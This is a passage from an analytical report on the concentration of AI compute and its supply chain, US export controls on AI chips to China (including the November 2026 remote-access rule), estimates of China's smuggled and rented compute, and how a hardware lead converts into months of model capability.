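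Dividing 10,000 by the score of 1,157 gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, between eight and nine. An uneven split among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would raise the score, but Epoch AI's figures leave little room for it to reach 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. By the standard competition lawyers use, ownership of AI compute is therefore only moderately concentrated.

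Akimitsu's scores for models, cloud services and the making of chips, with data as of July 2026, are as follows.

| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19% (top provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top maker) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
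| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The packaging score is 90 squared, or 8,100. Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that the sources name and treats the rest as negligible, so the true scores are at least this high. He has no full score for accelerators, but he reports that one firm supplies about 86 per cent of them, which alone would add about 7,400 to the score.

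The first row is the weakest. It covers one day in July on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to whichever company's model they choose, so it leaves out people who talk to ChatGPT directly. OpenRouter's customers also like to switch between models, so the data probably make the market look more competitive than it is. Akimitsu instead counts the organisations that produce leading models. The score by organisation was around 490 in 2025. The score by the developer's home country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026 (a provisional figure), because nearly all the organisations are American or Chinese. The American and Chinese governments therefore have authority over most of an industry that no single company dominates.

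The scores suggest that suppliers have more leverage than owners or tenants. A cloud customer who dislikes Microsoft's terms can try Google or Oracle, but a chip designer has very few alternatives to TSMC for packaging. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the tightest parts of the chain, also limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while the supply of processor dies did not, according to Epoch AI.

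American competition authorities can do little about these suppliers, most of which are foreign. Akimitsu points out that a merger review cannot create a second maker of lithography machines. Governments that want to change this part of the supply chain have to use export controls, subsidies or new sources of supply, so any government that can regulate a company like ASML shares its leverage.

### Built at the refinery

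Some of the highest concentration scores in the AI supply chain are for minerals. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, which gives a score of 9,804. It also refines 79 per cent of cobalt (6,241) and processes 90 per cent of rare earths (8,100) and 93 per cent of graphite (8,649).

China's dominance in critical minerals comes more from mining and refining than from geology. Akimitsu scored how concentrated each mineral was among countries at three stages: ore in the ground, ore from the mine and refined material. Wherever he had the data, concentration rose at each stage. For graphite, the score went from 1,833 in the ground to 6,114 at the mine and 8,649 after processing. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves and 1.3 per cent of its cobalt, yet it refines most of the world's cobalt. Brazil has about a quarter of the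 reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either. Cobalt is a partial exception because its ore is already concentrated in the ground, with half of it in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Gallium has no ore of its own. Producers recover the tiny amounts found in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, while refining the bauxite into alumina. Western plants produce about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost no gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived.

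China's dominance therefore comes from factories that other countries could also build, but it is still hard to undo. A private company has little reason to build a refinery if the dominant producer can cut prices until the newcomer goes bankrupt, and Akimitsu thinks new mines and refineries would take years even with government help.

He also explains why a cheap material can be a serious weakness. If an input makes up a share *θ* of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in its price raises the product's cost by about *θ* per cent. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add only about 0.1 per cent. A supplier could charge far more without chip buyers much noticing, but if it stopped selling, factories could not make the chip at any price. Controlling such a material is therefore potentially a strong threat, even though it brings in little income.

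The mineral scores are not quite comparable with the others because they count each country as one seller, while the scores for memory or packaging count each firm separately. Chinese refiners may compete with one another, and they act as a single supplier only when their government makes them, as it has with export licences for gallium.

### Reading the numbers with care

A high market share does not prove market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who argues that a market can become concentrated because efficient firms win customers, and that only a study of the particular market can show whether this is the reason. A low HHI does not rule out a powerful owner either, partly because the figure depends on how the market is defined. A developer that needs 300,000 linked accelerators next month may have only two or three possible suppliers, whatever the worldwide HHI for cloud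 services. During a shortage it may have none, even in a market with eight equal sellers, if all eight are sold out.

Even competing AI models may all run on the same cloud or the same make of chip, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. He argues that a company exercises a kind of private government when its contracts and technical choices set important conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. In his view, the risk to their rights is greatest when they need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions, and have nowhere to appeal. Of these four conditions, market share is evidence only about how easily people can replace the provider.

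H100-equivalents leave out memory and networking, which matter a lot to a model working through a long task. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that includes them. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The Russian technology site iXBT gives details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for half of the world's arithmetic capacity but about 73 per cent of its capacity to run agents.

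The second figure is a better measure of AI labour, and companies that own a lot of Blackwell chips have more AI labour than their share of H100-equivalents would lead one to expect. Google's lead depends mostly on TPUs and could look quite different on the new index. The index is also rough, because it leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI tested it with a real model, the newest Blackwell system delivered about half the predicted output.

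Government-owned compute is the hardest to identify. Epoch AI's ownership estimates put the American national laboratories in "Other", along with smaller cloud companies and businesses that buy their own chips, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of that category. Nvidia attributes about 15 per cent of its 2025 AI sales to "sovereign AI", its term for projects supported by governments outside the United States, but companies appear to own most of that hardware. The "China" category covers all the chips that mainland buyers obtained through official channels and does not separate the state from private firms. If an army bought accelerators through an ordinary server company, the chips would probably be counted in the world total without being identifiable as the army's. This gap matters because an owner who wanted to defy a government would need to know how much compute that government had.

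## What United States export controls did to China's supply of compute

An owner of compute who defied a government would still need new chips every few years, and the government could try to block them. The United States has been trying to do this to Chinese companies since October 2022. Those companies have the money to buy the best chips and the engineers to use them, so this is the closest thing to an experiment in taking compute away by law. Four years later, they own or rent several million H100-equivalents of compute, a large part of it obtained through gaps in the rules or by breaking them.

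The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls. It usually requires sellers to apply for a licence rather than banning sales outright, and it can grant an application, refuse it or leave it unanswered. BIS claims authority over Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because its "foreign direct product" rules cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment, and every leading chip factory uses some. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), a legal summary of the first controls, described them as still unilateral and predicted that their long-term effect would depend greatly on whether Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union imposed similar ones.

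### How a regulation measures a chip

Under its export rules, BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Epoch AI gives the H100's peak rate as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Multiplying by the number of bits makes chips comparable at different precisions. A chip usually handles 16-bit numbers at about half the speed of 8-bit ones, so its score is about the same either way. Where the scores differ, the higher one counts.

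Like H100-equivalents, TPP leaves out memory and the connections between chips. A chip designer can still sell performance that a rule does not measure, and Nvidia did so twice.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that reached two thresholds, one for arithmetic performance (equivalent to a TPP of 4,800) and one for the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800 in China, which had slower connections than the A100 and H100 but the same TPP.

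A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test. It also covered some slower chips with high performance for their silicon area, so that buyers could not make up the loss by using more small, efficient chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of about 2,370, just under a 2,400 threshold in the new rule, and gave it plenty of fast memory, which inference needs but TPP does not count.

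ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses Epoch AI's data in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* to estimate what Chinese buyers legally bought from Nvidia in each period.

| Chip | Period of legal sale | TPP | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | about 4,990 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | about 4,990 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
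| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | about 15,830 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | after October 2023, until April 2025 | about 2,370 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

On these figures, about 86 per cent of the Nvidia compute that China bought legally arrived after the first controls took effect. The controls did lower the quality of the chips. Almost seven H20s were needed to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, and Chinese companies that wanted to train leading models on legally imported chips had to rely largely on A100s, A800s and H800s. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at answering users' requests, so the H100-equivalent figure understates what China gained from the H20.

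### The diffusion rule

By early 2025 the obvious weakness in the controls was that exporters could legally ship chips to a third country, from which they could go on to China. In its last days the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It also controlled exports of the model weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced closed models, the first time BIS had treated an AI model much as it treated chips.

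No one ever had to comply with the diffusion rule. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, days before most of the duties were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and lawyers were meanwhile unsure which older restrictions had survived, because it had restated some of them (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence to receive advanced chips.

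The diffusion rule is good evidence for the legal theorists' point that a right to exclude is only as strong as officials' willingness to enforce it. The United States had the same leverage over chip supply before and after May 2025, and chose not to use it on most of the world. A published but unenforced rule still has some effect, since a cautious exporter may obey it anyway.

### Putting a price on permission

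In April 2025 BIS began to require a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped sales. It reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chips in China. China's government then discouraged its companies from buying them.

In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the H100's processing speed with more and faster memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had argued against such sales. It calculated that they would let Chinese developers build supercomputers that performed about as well as the leading American ones but cost roughly 50 per cent more. It also said that no Chinese company planned a chip to match the H200 before late 2027.

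In January 2026, BIS changed its rules to review case by case applications to sell chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which had previously faced a presumption of denial (BIS, 2026). Sellers had to show that the exports would not disadvantage American buyers and submit the chips for independent testing in the United States, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, published by the Russian trade publication ServerNews.

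The government's share rose to 25 per cent, which it collects as a tariff. Sending the chips through the United States for testing helps, because the Constitution forbids a tax on exports but allows one on chips imported from Taiwan. The United States was now acting rather like Cohen's landowner, since it could keep others from something they needed and charged for its consent.

Licence applications are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a statutory power to publish them. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Korea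 JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. All four are on the Defense Department's list of companies that it believes support China's military.

The published records mark the approved orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia has said it stopped shipping chips of this generation to China. One reason, as Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* explains, is that China had in effect blocked their import to push its companies towards domestic chips, though a large number are reportedly in Hong Kong. Either government could stop this trade, and for much of 2026 Beijing did. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added at least 880,000 H100-equivalents to China's supply.

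### Renting the chips instead

The October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it had no provision on renting them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that the export rules don't apply to a company selling computing capacity, because it ships nothing to its customer. So a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could still rent one in Malaysia.

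Many Chinese companies used data centers abroad, with the largest known sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. The chips, the engineers and the models they trained were much the same as they would have been without the controls, but the data centers were in other countries and belonged to Malaysian or American companies.

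Chinese companies thus came to rent chips, which left them vulnerable to the owners' decisions. In early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern. No rule clearly forbade the lease at the time, but Oracle, which has a great deal of business in Washington, gave way. The government's power over China's supply of compute therefore extended beyond its published rules.

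### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a 132-page interim final rule, which took effect on publication in the Federal Register three days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes its aim as keeping companies from "countries of concern" from using American chips remotely to train advanced models. (Following an executive order, the text calls artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" throughout.)

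The main provision creates a licence duty for data centres that give Chinese companies a significant amount of compute, wherever the data centre stands. It also covers companies with headquarters in Macau or in other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the chips added together. Dividing by the H100's score gives

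12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so the limit is the same. This calculation gives the figure of "about 750 H100 or H200 chips" that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch. The limit is about 200 for the newest Blackwell chips, which have a TPP of around 60,000.

The threshold is low. At the power consumption given earlier, 758 H100s draw about a megawatt, and the Abilene campus has more than 1,300 times their capacity. That many chips could still be useful. The Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 hours, which 758 chips could supply in about five months if nothing went wrong. But V3 dates from 2024, and that figure excludes the experiments before the run.

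A data centre operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings, because the threshold applies to "linked data centers" that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the duty can arise after the sale, if a data centre that bought its chips for another purpose later starts renting them to Chinese companies. It adds that the duty also applies to American chips built into a foreign-made machine, however small a part of it they are.

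The seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, so the rule depends on people asking questions. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them, and to treat a refusal to answer as a red flag that they must resolve before selling. In effect, BIS is relying on Nvidia, server makers and cloud companies to check one another's compliance.

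Data centres that already served Chinese companies have from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide each case individually, and the rule does not list the factors BIS will consider.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. The rule rescinds the diffusion rule and makes it harder for foundries such as TSMC to make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. Foundries could previously clear some of these orders themselves.

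Three exemptions matter most:

- Companies with American headquarters or an American parent need no licence for the five countries, provided that the exporter reports the shipments.
- Data centres may rent any amount of compute to Chinese companies for "commercial recommender systems".
- Data centres inside the United States are outside the rule, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent in Virginia.

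The recommender exemption could be large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this is ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The same chips can rank videos and train models, and BIS would need to see what they are running to tell the difference. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, told ChinaTalk that the gap for American data centres could make Northern Virginia the new centre of Chinese AI. He thinks Commerce could close it at once with its existing powers.

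BIS also asserts that these restrictions are not entirely new. It says a chip sent to Malaysia so that a Chinese company could use it remotely was already "for an entity" in China, so the sale has needed a licence since 2023. Lawyers doubt this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it lacked that power. If a court agreed with the lawyers, it could strike down the rule, and Chinese companies could again rent chips from any provider willing to serve them.

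So far the rule has worked without raids or fines. TSMC and Samsung have reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese customers while they wait for licences. The Chinese developer Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that its model training would slow. The chips themselves did not change on 19 November, so this supports the view that law decides who can use hardware, at least where the companies involved have something to lose in America.

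### How much compute China has

Nobody publishes a reliable total for China's supply of compute, because Chinese companies have little reason to disclose restricted chips and cloud companies do not say which customers are Chinese. Several groups have tried to estimate it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates only smuggling, in two ways. The first estimates how many chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged by the end of 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators detect about 25 per cent of smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

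Epoch AI's other method uses the market for smuggled chips inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers, perhaps 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and allowed for buyers who bypass the sellers, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two methods, it estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, so the estimate could change a lot if either case failed in court.

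ChinaTalk published two counts of all China's compute in April 2026, by two writers who did not compare results until they had finished. Aqib Zakaria's count added up chips by source:

| Source | H100-equivalents (median) | 90 per cent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
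| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |

The total is 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

In the demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimates China's chip purchases from how much compute the country uses. He estimates that answering requests to chatbots, business software, recommender systems and surveillance takes the full capacity of 237,000 H100-equivalents. Deployed chips are idle for part of the day, so at 55 per cent utilisation this requires 431,000. Training adds another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, with the rest in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives an estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents bought.

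The two counts were independent, but their agreement could easily be luck. Nobody knows the true percentage, and the answer would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent. The method also arguably counts some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests. Dividing only the chips in use, perhaps 270,000 on average, by 0.2 would give about 1.4 million.

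In the most recent estimate of this kind, from October 2026, the Institute for Progress put China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected 8.8 million in 2027. It attributed nearly half of the supply to remote access (about 24 per cent), which the controls had not covered, and smuggling (22 per cent), which they had failed to block.

ChinaTalk also revised its estimate of how much of China's compute came from rented chips. Shortly after the November rule, it still put the share at two-fifths. A week later, using a new model, it lowered the share to one-fifth of all compute, and put it at one-third of the compute suited to training the most advanced models.

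Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, while ChinaTalk puts the share at 16 per cent. Much of the gap is because Epoch AI's total leaves out rented chips. Without them, ChinaTalk's April count is 1.8 million, close to the total that Epoch AI's share implies. Most of the remaining difference arises because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips are Blackwells, which count for about 2.5 H100s each. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, estimated smuggling during 2024, and both groups borrowed from its estimate, so any mistakes in it would affect both.

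Timing explains some of the remaining difference between the counts, because they refer to dates up to ten months apart and the market roughly doubles in a year. It does not explain the fall in the rented share. Data centres in Johor and nearby Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If China now rents about 1.2 million, as ChinaTalk estimates, it is very unlikely to have rented a million at the start of the year, so the April estimate was probably too high.

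Whichever total is right, the range for smuggling alone is wide enough to change the assessment of how well the controls worked. The low end, 290,000, would be a limited leak, while the high end, 1.6 million, would mean that smuggling supplied most of the compute inside China.

### Catching people

Export controls can be enforced against smugglers only if someone detects the smuggling. BIS relies on export control officers stationed abroad to check that chips are where the buyer said they would be. CNAS has reported that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. One person cannot count the servers in every data centre in Johor or track them afterwards.

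Prosecutors have been more effective, though usually after the chips were gone. In the largest case, they allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that had no room to store or use them, and that brokers sent most of these on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Those charged include Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the authorities called a "fixer". Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a digest from an Australian research institute. The other charges remain unproven.

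The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did. Even a conviction would do little for the controls if the chips had already spent two years training Chinese models.

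Enforcement also depends on high-level politics. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, days before the remote-access rule came out, in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. About a week after the rule came out, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, although the allegations were still unresolved. ChinaTalk concluded that it was "up in the air" whether Commerce would enforce its own rule. By bringing back the head of the company with the most to lose from the rule, Trump sent a message to the officials who must apply it, though this does not prove that they will go easy on Nvidia.

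The government was already divided. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which do not normally write export rules. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was accused of stalling action against diversion. Yet BIS was strict in some of its decisions in the same period. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, about as much compute as China's whole rented supply, and BIS returned every application without acting on it.

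The United States can also suspend its controls. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own. In November 2025, during a truce in the trade war with China, it suspended that rule for one year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Being able to use such a rule in bargaining is a sign of power over hardware, but it also means that a Chinese company's access may depend on negotiations over something else.

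McGuire argues that the controls need a penalty that other companies will remember, like the nearly $9 billion that the French bank BNP Paribas paid in 2014 for breaking American sanctions. Without one, a data centre operator may decide that the profit is worth the risk.

### No second China

The evidence shows that legal changes altered who could buy and rent particular chips, but it cannot show how much compute China would have had without them, because there is no China without controls to compare against.

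Other factors also affected China's supply of compute. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each restriction, and their government blocked imports that Washington had approved. Memory shortages limited supply for every buyer. China spent heavily on its own chips, though Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2026 to be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. Comparing China with the United States therefore does not isolate the effect of the controls, because the gap also reflects these factors and the huge sums American companies have spent. Chinese models have stayed only about six months behind American ones, but this is a poor measure of the hardware shortage because developers can make up for some of it in other ways.

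Even badly enforced export controls reduce the number of chips that Chinese companies can buy. Smugglers charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia does not service what they sell. A Chinese company that pays double gets half as many chips for its money. Estimates of chips delivered do not include the ones that buyers could not afford.

ChinaTalk had no comparison case, so it modelled one. The model compares the growth of China's compute in large clusters with and without the November rule and expresses the difference as a delay. For every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, the delay at the end of 2028 is a little more than a month. If half the rented compute disappeared, the delay would be about half a year. About half the spread in the model's results comes from uncertainty about how far the rule will reach in practice, which depends on licensing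 decisions that BIS has not yet made.

Comparing places the rule covers with places it doesn't may give better evidence. Data centres in Johor now need a licence to rent to Chinese companies, while those in Virginia do not, and the same companies might use either. If Chinese rentals fall in Johor after February 2027 and rise in Virginia, the rule will have pushed those companies to rent elsewhere. If rentals fall in both places, something else is probably responsible, such as Beijing's pressure to use domestic chips.

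Even that would test only one kind of power, because the United States has been denying chips to foreign companies that cannot vote, have few allies in Congress and rarely go to its courts. It could do so because the chips depend on American technology that Chinese buyers cannot yet replace. The same controls would have had no effect if they had come from a country with identical laws but no chip industry.

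## How much capability a hardware lead buys, and for how long

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but that the leading Chinese models trailed American ones by only about 6.5 months, according to ServerNews. If such a large hardware lead produces such a small lead in models, the owners of the hardware may have less power than their share of the chips implies.

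The 16-fold figure is more plausible as a comparison of the top American labs with the top Chinese labs, including the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, which is how ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes it. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes it as America's advantage in total AI computing power. That cannot be right, because IFP puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and 16 times that would be about 74 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the whole world's stock at just over 15 million in January.

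### How to measure a gap in months

A gap in months is the time since a leading model first did as well as the follower's best model does now. If a Chinese lab releases a model in December that matches an American model from June, the gap is six months. If the lab then releases nothing until March, the gap grows to nine. It widens by a month every month between releases and shrinks suddenly with each new model, so two careful estimates can differ just because they date from different months.

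The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same comparison because the best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In November, the same firm's index gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall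 behind*. An 18-point gap can amount to only three months of progress when the leading models are improving quickly.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's time horizons instead. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that open-weight models reached any given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate was close to Epoch AI's at the time, which was about four months.

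The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. In October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, comparing China's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cites a joint American and British government assessment that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities, although its developer, Moonshot, had compared it to the best American models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the institute's estimate was six to ten months.

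There are two reasons to think the usual figures are too low. First, developers can train for tests whose questions are public, even without meaning to. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, in which Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Second, these comparisons use public release dates, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk adds about two months for this. So the labs' best models could well be eight or nine months ahead, even if customers see a lead of three.

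### Turning compute into months

IFP expected a much longer lead. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, it calculated that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 3.25 months. At that rate, an American lab that gave up half its compute would lose only about three months of its lead, and one with ten times its rival's compute would lead by about 11 months.

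The rule follows from two kinds of growth. Developers get more chips each year, and better methods get more out of every chip. Multiplying the two gives the growth in "effective compute". If methods improve sixfold a year and hardware grows 2.5 times, effective compute grows 6 × 2.5 = 15 times. A lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute will then take about a year to reach the leader's present level:

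months behind = 12 × log(16) ÷ log(15) ≈ 12.3.

This simple calculation assumes that the two labs learn of better methods at the same time and put all their extra hardware into training. If neither used more hardware and only the methods improved, the answer would be about 19 months.

Other writers have converted compute into time differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put America's compute at five times China's but expected a lead of only three to six months. It argued, in part, that each country divides its chips among many companies and uses, and that the compute available to a single project matters most. It estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent, and the Chinese lab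 DeepSeek barely 1 per cent.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes the same point about policy, arguing that China does not need as many chips as the United States if it can gather enough of them in one lab. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and would have about 7 million a year later if it kept quadrupling. If China had put all 4.6 million of its H100-equivalents into a single project, OpenAI's advantage at that point would be about 1.5 times, which the 3.25-month rule converts into less than two months. A real merger would be extremely hard, because the chips are of many makes, sit in several countries and already run chatbots and recommender systems. But pooling existing chips can greatly shrink a national lead in hardware.

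### Better methods

The sixfold yearly fall in training compute mentioned earlier is also the estimate that Anson Ho and colleagues give in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year from now, and less than 3 × 10^24 the year after. A lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could therefore train today's best model in about a year and a half, using only better methods. With the highest estimate mentioned earlier, 60-fold a year, it would need only about eight months. (That estimate probably includes some gains from copying stronger models.)

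Better methods alone do not close the gap at the frontier, because the leader uses them too. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a lab with little compute might catch up by finding better algorithms and data faster than richer labs do, copying those labs' innovations, or using their models to help train its own.

The evidence for the first way is mixed. DeepSeek's more efficient designs have been among the best in the field, and Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in architecture. But Ho sees little reason to expect labs with few chips to discover more than labs that can run many more experiments, and ChinaTalk notes that American labs can use published Chinese methods too. The other two ways favour the follower, because a leader has nobody to copy.

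### Learning from the leader's models

In distillation, a language model learns to imitate another model's output, rather than to predict text from the internet as it does early in training. Leading developers now get many of their improvements from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve a problem over and over and learns from its successes. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Distillation is valuable because it gives a lab worked solutions without using compute on all the failed attempts.

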